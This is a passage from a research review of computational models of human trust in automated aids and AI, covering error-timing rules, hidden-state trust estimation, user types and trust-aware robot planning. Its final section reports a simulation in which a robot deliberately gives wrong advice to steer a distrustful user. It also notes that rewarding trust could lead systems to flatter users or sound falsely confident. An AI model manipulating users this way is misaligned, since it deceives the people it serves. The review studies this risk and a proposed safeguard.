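Under counting, the late error lowers trust much less than the early one, but both orders end at the same level. Under error correction, the late error lowers trust slightly more, because trust was higher when it came, and final trust is 9 points lower than with the early error. Twenty more correct answers would reduce this recency effect to about 3 points.

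The experiments on error timing do not clearly favor either rule. Freel and colleagues found the lowest trust when a severe false alarm came last, as error correction predicts, although the difference was not firmly established. In Proctor's driverless pods, early and late failures led to identical final ratings, which fits counting. But with the learning rates above, error correction predicts a gap of only about 2 points, which small pilot trials could not have detected. Neither rule explains why the participants with entomology training gave a lower final estimate of the classifier's accuracy when its errors came first. Counting predicts no difference, and error correction predicts a lower estimate when the errors come last.

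Error correction explains recovery more easily than counting does. People who wore the robotic gripper had regained roughly their earlier level of trust by the end. With a learning rate of 0.1 after successes, the 27 good grasps at the end would close 94% of the gap between their trust and complete trust. If people instead kept a count of successes and failures, the 12 failures would still lower their trust.

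The pharmacists' ratings fit neither rule. Taken at face value, the published figures mean that trust fell by about 24 points after the first error and about 16 after the twentieth. Error correction can produce a 24-point fall, but later falls would shrink only if trust itself had dropped. Under counting, later falls shrink far too much. If one early error lowered a counting user's trust from 80 to 56, the twentieth could lower it by little more than 1 point, whatever weight the user gave to successes.

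Both rules also fail when reliability changes gradually. At the end of Holland and Neyedli's experiment, people trusted the declining aid more than the improving one. Counting predicts equal trust in the two aids, and error correction predicts more trust in the improving one.

The rule also doesn't match the evidence on how quickly trust levels off. When errors have the higher learning rate, average trust should level off sooner with a less reliable aid, because k is larger (0.08 at 70% reliability and 0.05 at 100% in the example). In the warning-light experiment, trust instead leveled off soonest when the light was always right. This is weak evidence against the rule, because ratings of a perfect light soon reach the top of a seven-point scale, and occasional errors make it harder to see when trust has leveled off.

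### A contest between 18 models

*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of models. The researchers reanalyzed data from their earlier experiment with three tasks, in which people estimated the AI's accuracy after each of ten trials per task. These estimates are beliefs about accuracy, not ratings of trust. For each person and task, the researchers looked for the model that best matched the ten estimates, with a penalty for models with more adjustable numbers.

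In the main comparison, 13 models had to generate all ten estimates from the person's opening belief and the AI's record. The table shows how some of them did on the 656 series the researchers could classify.

| Model | Series it described best |
|---|---|
| The estimate never changes | 233 (35.5%) |
| Error correction with two learning rates | 171 (26.1%) |
| Plain counting, but small changes go unreported | 33 (5.0%) |
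| Error correction with one learning rate | 28 (4.3%) |
| Counting with one adjustable weight for all answers | 18 (2.7%) |
| Plain counting | 6 (0.9%) |

Error correction with two learning rates did best among the models in which estimates change. None of the 18 models used separate weights for counts of successes and errors, as Guo and Yang's model does, so this result doesn't show that error correction beats their model. The same two-rate model would also fit someone who reacted more strongly to successes, so these totals don't show that people reacted more strongly to errors.

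Ten estimates are also too few to identify a model reliably. When Biswas and colleagues simulated people who followed the two-rate rule, they identified that rule only 40% of the time. This share fell to 13.4% when they added five models that predict each change from the person's previous estimate. A model in which people's responsiveness changes partway through did slightly better, at 15.4%.

A bigger problem for all the equations is that 67% of the estimates did not change after feedback, while plain counting predicts that only about 5% would stay the same. In the earlier analysis, people seemed to move about half as far as a consistent learner would. The new analysis suggests that this average combines many estimates that did not move with a smaller number that moved nearly the full distance (0.95 of it). Selecting only the estimates that moved also selects for larger changes, so the 0.95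 doesn't show that people are nearly perfect learners.

An unchanged estimate may mean that the person's belief did not change, or only that it changed too little to be worth moving the slider. The second possibility could distort measurements of the negativity asymmetry. For example, a user who has counted 18 successes and two errors might move the slider only when their belief is at least 2 points away from their last report. One error lowers their belief by 4 points, which they report at once. A success raises it by half a point, so they report nothing until the fifth success in a row. This user would appear to ignore most successes, even though they give successes and errors equal weight.

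Biswas and colleagues also tested a form of counting in which old answers gradually lose weight. If the totals shrink by 5% before each new answer, they level off at the equivalent of 20 answers. The effect of each new answer starts large, shrinks, and then holds steady. This pattern is closer to the pharmacists' ratings than the patterns from ordinary counting or error correction. But the two versions of this model together were the best fit for only 39 of the 656 series.

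### What it takes to make damage permanent

Under both counting and error correction, the effect of an early error fades if the user keeps seeing correct answers, but it fades much faster under error correction. In the 20-answer example, suppose that 100 correct answers follow the early error. The counting user's trust will be about 2 points lower than if the first answer had been right, while the error-correcting user's will be less than 0.1 points lower. A researcher who believes that early errors do permanent damage would have to add something to either rule.

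The loop of disuse is one such addition, and it works with either rule because people who stop using the AI no longer see its correct answers. Raeth and Reising instead put a ceiling on recovery when they adapted Lee and Moray's equation for fighter pilots. The ceiling lies between 5 and 10 on the ten-point scale. Past faults, poor past performance and danger all lower it with equal weight, though they describe the link with danger as a conjecture. The ceiling rises again as time passes after the faults. In their simulation of a flight with seven failures, trust returned to 90%, so this mechanism delays recovery but does not prevent it.

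In *Human Autonomy Teaming*, Unrein, Letouzé and colleagues propose a model based on hysteresis in materials, where an effect lags behind its cause. In their model, trust changes according to a nonlinear relation between trust and expectation.

In one of the 18 models, early errors could permanently lower trust even if the user sees every answer. The model assumes that people soften evidence that contradicts their current opinion. Someone whose trust is above 50% counts an error as partly a success, and someone below 50% counts a success as partly an error. Suppose 40% of each contradicting result is counted the opposite way and the aid is right 70% of the time. A user above 50% will settle at an estimate of 82% (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4). If a few early errors push a user below 50%, that user will settle at 42% (0.7 × 0.6) and probably stay there. With an aid that is right 90% of the time, the second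 user's estimate would climb toward 54%, pass 50% and then keep rising.

This could explain the entomology result. In Biswas and colleagues' data, where feedback after every answer left less opportunity to soften an error, the model best described only 32 of the 656 series.

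## Predicting an individual user's trust

A machine could adapt to its users if it could estimate how much each of them trusts it. A driver-assistance system might explain its braking to a driver who has just lost trust in it, and remind an overly trusting driver to watch the road. But nobody can observe trust directly, and asking for a rating interrupts the work. The machine therefore has to infer trust from records of its own successes and errors and of the user's behavior.

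### Inferring a hidden level of trust

A hidden-state model assumes that each user is always at some level of trust, which the machine cannot see. Suppose there are only two levels, high and low, with these probabilities:

- After a success, a user with low trust has a 10% chance of moving to high trust.
- After an error, a user with high trust has a 30% chance of moving to low trust.
- A user accepts advice 90% of the time when trust is high and 40% of the time when it is low.

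The machine starts with an 80% probability that a user's trust is high, then makes an error. Because of the 30% chance of moving down, the probability falls to 56% (0.8 × 0.7). The user then overrides the next recommendation. People with high trust do this 10% of the time and people with low trust 60% of the time, so the probability that trust is high becomes

0.56 × 0.10 / (0.56 × 0.10 + 0.44 × 0.60) = 0.175.

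If the user had accepted the recommendation, the probability of high trust would have risen to 74%. If the overridden recommendation turns out to be right, the probability of high trust rises to about 26%, and the user has a 53% chance of accepting the next recommendation.

Researchers estimate these probabilities by recording the outcomes and decisions of many users, then searching for the probabilities that would make those decisions most likely.

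Users can also override an AI because they are confident in themselves, like the woman who ignores her navigation app near home. Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023) account for this in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics* by giving each user two hidden levels, one for trust and one for self-confidence. They fitted and tested the model with data from 340 people.

### OPTIMo and the supervised drone

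Anqi Xu and Gregory Dudek developed OPTIMo, a hidden-state model of a person's trust in a robot they supervise. It replaces the two levels of trust with a scale from 0 to 1. *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016) tested it with 21 roboticists who watched a simulated drone follow coastlines, roads and forest paths. They could take over the steering at any time. They also pressed buttons to report whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same, and rated their trust after each one-minute session.

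OPTIMo updates its estimate of the user's trust every few seconds. It first shifts the estimate up or down according to the drone's performance, and widens it to allow for uncertainty. It then gives more weight to the levels of trust that fit what the user did. It treats a takeover as a sign of low or falling trust unless the drone's target has just changed, because the user must then steer toward the new target anyway. The model also allows for accidental button presses, which several participants reported.

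Xu fitted the model separately to each person using five sessions and tested it on the next five. For one participant, the model correctly predicted in 72% of three-second intervals whether the person was steering. This person's estimated trust rose by 0.0064 per interval while the drone performed well. It fell by 0.0118 when the drone first failed and by 0.0089 in each further interval until the drone recovered.

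The same experiment gives mixed evidence on whether behavior reveals trust. People's trust ratings were strongly related to how often they took over, and less strongly to how often the drone failed to find a boundary. But when people repeated the same scenarios, their ratings changed significantly even though they took over about as often as before.

### A model fitted without trust ratings

*Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2023) fitted a hidden-state model to only people's decisions. The 245 participants judged whether each of 20 people earned more than $50,000 a year, with advice from an AI that was right 15 times. After each judgment, they learned whether it was correct. They earned 10 points for a correct judgment and lost 5 points for a wrong one in one group, or 20 in the other.

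The model has three hidden levels of trust. A person's background and first task affect their starting level. After that, the current task, the stakes and the result of the last decision affect how the person moves between levels and how likely they are to accept advice. The model predicted individual decisions better than five rivals, including a neural network and a cost-benefit calculation. An explicit equation for trust sometimes did about as well at predicting what share of the group would accept the advice, but it did worse for individuals.

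It is less clear that the hidden levels represent trust. Li and colleagues labeled them low, medium and high according to how often people at each level accepted advice. Some movements between levels make sense. People at the high level who accepted a recommendation were about 15 percentage points more likely to stay there if it was right than if it was wrong. But people at the low level who accepted a recommendation were 23 points more likely to move up to medium if it was wrong.

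Wrong advice should not raise trust. The apparent rise may come from a small number of cases, since people at the model's low level accept advice least often, or the hidden level may reflect something other than trust. The model can still help predict whether someone will accept the next recommendation. To show that it also measures trust, researchers would have to compare its estimates with people's own ratings of their trust.

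### Learning from earlier users

The weighted counting model needs four numbers for each user, which are the starting totals for successes and errors and the weight of each. A new user has given too few ratings to determine these numbers well, so Guo and Yang also use data from earlier users:

1. They fit the four numbers to each earlier user, which shows what values are common.
2. The new user rates their trust after each of ten training trials.
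3. The model finds the four numbers that best fit both the new user's ratings and what is common among earlier users.
4. It predicts trust from the system's record, and revises the four numbers whenever the user gives another rating, here after every tenth trial.

They tested this method on the 39 people who had worked with simulated drones for 100 trials, treating each person in turn as the new user and the other 38 as earlier users. Its root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives large misses extra weight, was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's equation and 0.139 for OPTIMo.

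This comparison was unfair to OPTIMo, whose main advantage is that it learns from users' behavior. Guo and Yang removed its information about that behavior so that all three models would rely on the drones' record.

Asking users for trust ratings more often improved the predictions more efficiently than training for longer. Asking every fifth trial instead of every tenth, which adds about nine ratings, reduced the error from 0.072 to 0.064. Extending the training from 5 trials to 40 reduced it by the same amount, from 0.076 to 0.068.

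Guo and Yang did not compare their model with the simplest alternative, which assumes that trust has not changed since the user's last rating. That alternative might have predicted trust nearly as well, because most participants' trust varied early on and then settled.

*Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) also uses a beta distribution, but updates the trust estimate during a task instead of at the end. A robot that tracks the uncertainty of its estimate could request a rating only when that uncertainty is high.

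### Three types of user

The model predicted some people's trust much better than others'. Guo and Yang sorted the 39 participants by two measures, the model's error and the average logarithm of their trust ratings, which separates people who give ratings near zero from everyone else. They identified three types:

- "Bayesian decision makers" change their trust much as the model predicts.
- "Oscillators" have trust that swings widely.
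- "Disbelievers" have low trust throughout.

*Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024) found the same three types among 130 people who used a threat detector that was right 62 to 70% of the time: 91 Bayesian decision makers, 25 disbelievers and 14 oscillators.

The weights in the fitted model differed greatly between types. On average, an error had slightly less weight than a success among Bayesian decision makers (1.88 against 2.21), but 15 times as much weight as a success among disbelievers (6.48 against 0.43). Errors had more weight than successes in the average over all 130 people (2.57 against 1.64) only because of the disbelievers. A minority of users may therefore account for much of the extra weight on errors that researchers find in group averages. These averages could also depend heavily on a few people with extreme values.

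Chung and Yang then tried to predict each person's type from a questionnaire they filled out before the experiment. Seven of the 28 traits it measured differed between the types. Disbelievers tended to be more neurotic and to expect less of automation. Oscillators scored higher on extraversion, positive mood, intellect and belief in traditional gender roles. With so many traits, one or two would probably differ by chance, and none of the seven differences would remain significant after a strict correction for 28 comparisons.

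A decision tree, which sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions about the seven traits, predicted their type with 70% accuracy. But 91 of the 130 people were Bayesian decision makers, so guessing that type for everyone would also be right 70% of the time. Unlike that guess, the tree can identify the rarer types, reportedly including 88% of disbelievers and all the oscillators.

Even those figures are probably too favorable. Chung and Yang describe testing the tree on a fifth of the participants, or 26 people, but no whole number of correct predictions out of 26 gives 70.0%. The figures match 91 correct predictions for all 130 participants, including 22 of the 25 disbelievers, so they seem to include the people whose data the researchers used to build the tree. If so, the tree also mislabeled 36 of the 91 Bayesian decision makers, and it correctly identified the same number of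 disbelievers and oscillators combined.

### Confident and skeptical drivers

In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction*, Liu, Akash and colleagues (2021) found two groups of participants instead of three. Participants watched a simulated automated car pass through ten intersections, pressed a key if they wanted to take over, and rated their trust after each intersection. At some intersections the car braked late and hard. The researchers analyzed 138 people's trust curves using 12 features, such as initial trust and how fast trust fell after a bad stop.

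One study classified 102 people as "confident" and 36 as "skeptical". The skeptical group started with less trust, lost it faster and had less trust during recovery. Using a separate model for each group reduced the mean squared error of trust predictions by about 30% compared with one model for everyone. Dividing people by age, gender or driving style helped much less or not at all.

The 30% improvement probably overstates what a real car could achieve with a new driver. Liu and colleagues assigned people to groups using their ratings from the whole drive, including the ratings the models then had to predict. Knowing that someone was in the skeptical group therefore revealed that their ratings would be fairly low. The researchers suggest that a short period of driving would be enough to assign a new driver to a group, but they did not test this.

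### Whether the types are real

All three studies used k-means clustering, which divides people into a chosen number of groups, making the members of each group as similar as possible. The method can produce three groups even if people differ only by degree, just as a teacher can divide a class into short, medium and tall students. Researchers choose the number of groups using rules of thumb. Liu and colleagues used a score that measures how well separated the groups are, with a maximum of 1. Two groups scored best, but at only 0.45, which usually indicates weak separation.

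The measures researchers choose also affect which types they find. Sorting people by their average trust and by the model's prediction error tends to produce one group with low trust, one that the model predicts badly, and one with everyone else. Finding these three types again with the same measures is therefore weaker evidence for them than finding them with different measures.

The oscillators are the most doubtful type, because they are defined by how badly the model predicts their trust. They might follow a different rule, such as error correction with high learning rates, under which trust keeps swinging. Oscillators also checked the detector's work about as often as Bayesian decision makers did (54% versus 51% of trials).

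There is better evidence for persistent distrust. Disbelievers checked the detector's work on 78% of trials and followed it without checking on only 18%, while Bayesian decision makers followed it without checking on 42%. Low ratings therefore reflect a real difference between people, but disbelievers may be one end of a range rather than a separate type. Researchers could test this by having the same people use a different system weeks later, and by checking whether the types predict trust better than a continuous measure of distrust does.

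### Planning with a model of trust

A machine that can estimate a person's trust can also plan how to change it. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) describes a robot that observes the state of its task but has only a probability estimate of its partner's trust. The robot chooses actions for their effect on the whole task, which includes what each action will reveal about the partner's trust and how it will change that trust.

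A robot clearing a table might move three plastic bottles before it touches a wine glass. If it moved the glass first, a person with little trust in it would probably intervene. Seeing it handle the bottles safely could give that person enough trust to let it move the glass. This helps if the robot is good with glasses, but otherwise the person could end up trusting it too much.

*Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) found that such planning can lead a robot to reduce trust on purpose. In the paper's simulation, a robot and a person search 15 sites for threats. At each site, the robot recommends whether the person should wear protective gear, which is slow to put on. The robot's reward depends only on saving time and avoiding injury. Trust follows the weighted counting model, with a weight of 10 for a success and 20 for an error. The chance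 that the person follows the robot's advice equals their trust.

The result depends on what the robot assumes about people who don't follow its advice. If it assumes that they use their own judgment, it gives honest advice, because its information is better than theirs. If it assumes that they do the opposite of what it recommends, it can benefit from distrust by giving deliberately wrong advice. At a trust of 0.1, such advice leads to the right action 90% of the time, as often as honest advice does at a trust of 0.9.

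Under this second assumption, the worst level of trust for the robot is 0.5, because it cannot predict what the person will do. Because of the negativity asymmetry, the robot can move trust away from 0.5 faster by lowering it than by raising it. If both totals in the counting model are 50, a correct recommendation raises trust to 0.55 (60 / 110), but a wrong one lowers it to 0.42 (50 / 120). The robot therefore gives bad advice deliberately, even when trust is slightly above 0.5.

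Guo and colleagues propose a second reward to prevent this. The robot gets a bonus whenever its recommendation is right, which under the model also raises trust. The bonus is large at the first sites and shrinks almost to zero by the last. The table shows average results over 10,000 simulated missions. In these missions, the robot had accurate sensors, and when the person didn't follow its advice, they did the opposite, as the robot assumed. Scores closer to zero are better.

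| Starting trust | Robot's reward | Mission score | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | Mission only | −798 | 0.60 |
| 0.67 | Mission and bonus | −801 | 0.63 |
| 0.33 | Mission only | −768 | 0.22 |
| 0.33 | Mission and bonus | −833 | 0.35 |

With the bonus, the robot gave honest advice in most situations early in the mission, but it could still manipulate a distrustful person at the last site. The bonus hardly worsened the mission score when trust started high, but when trust started low, it made the score about 8% worse and barely raised trust above its starting level.

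However, the bonus helped when the robot was wrong about the person. When trust started low and the person actually used their own judgment, the robot scored −809 without the bonus and −763 with it. A correct assumption about the person helped more, giving a score of −711 without the bonus.

This simulation had no human participants, and few users may consistently do the opposite of what they are told. The simulation does show that a machine can learn to manipulate trust without being rewarded for it, if distrust is useful under the machine's model of the user.

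The proposed bonus is fairly safe because the robot can earn it only by being right. If designers instead rewarded trust directly, as measured by users' trust ratings or how often they accept advice, a system could earn the reward by agreeing with users, sounding confident or ordering its outputs so that the last ones are good.
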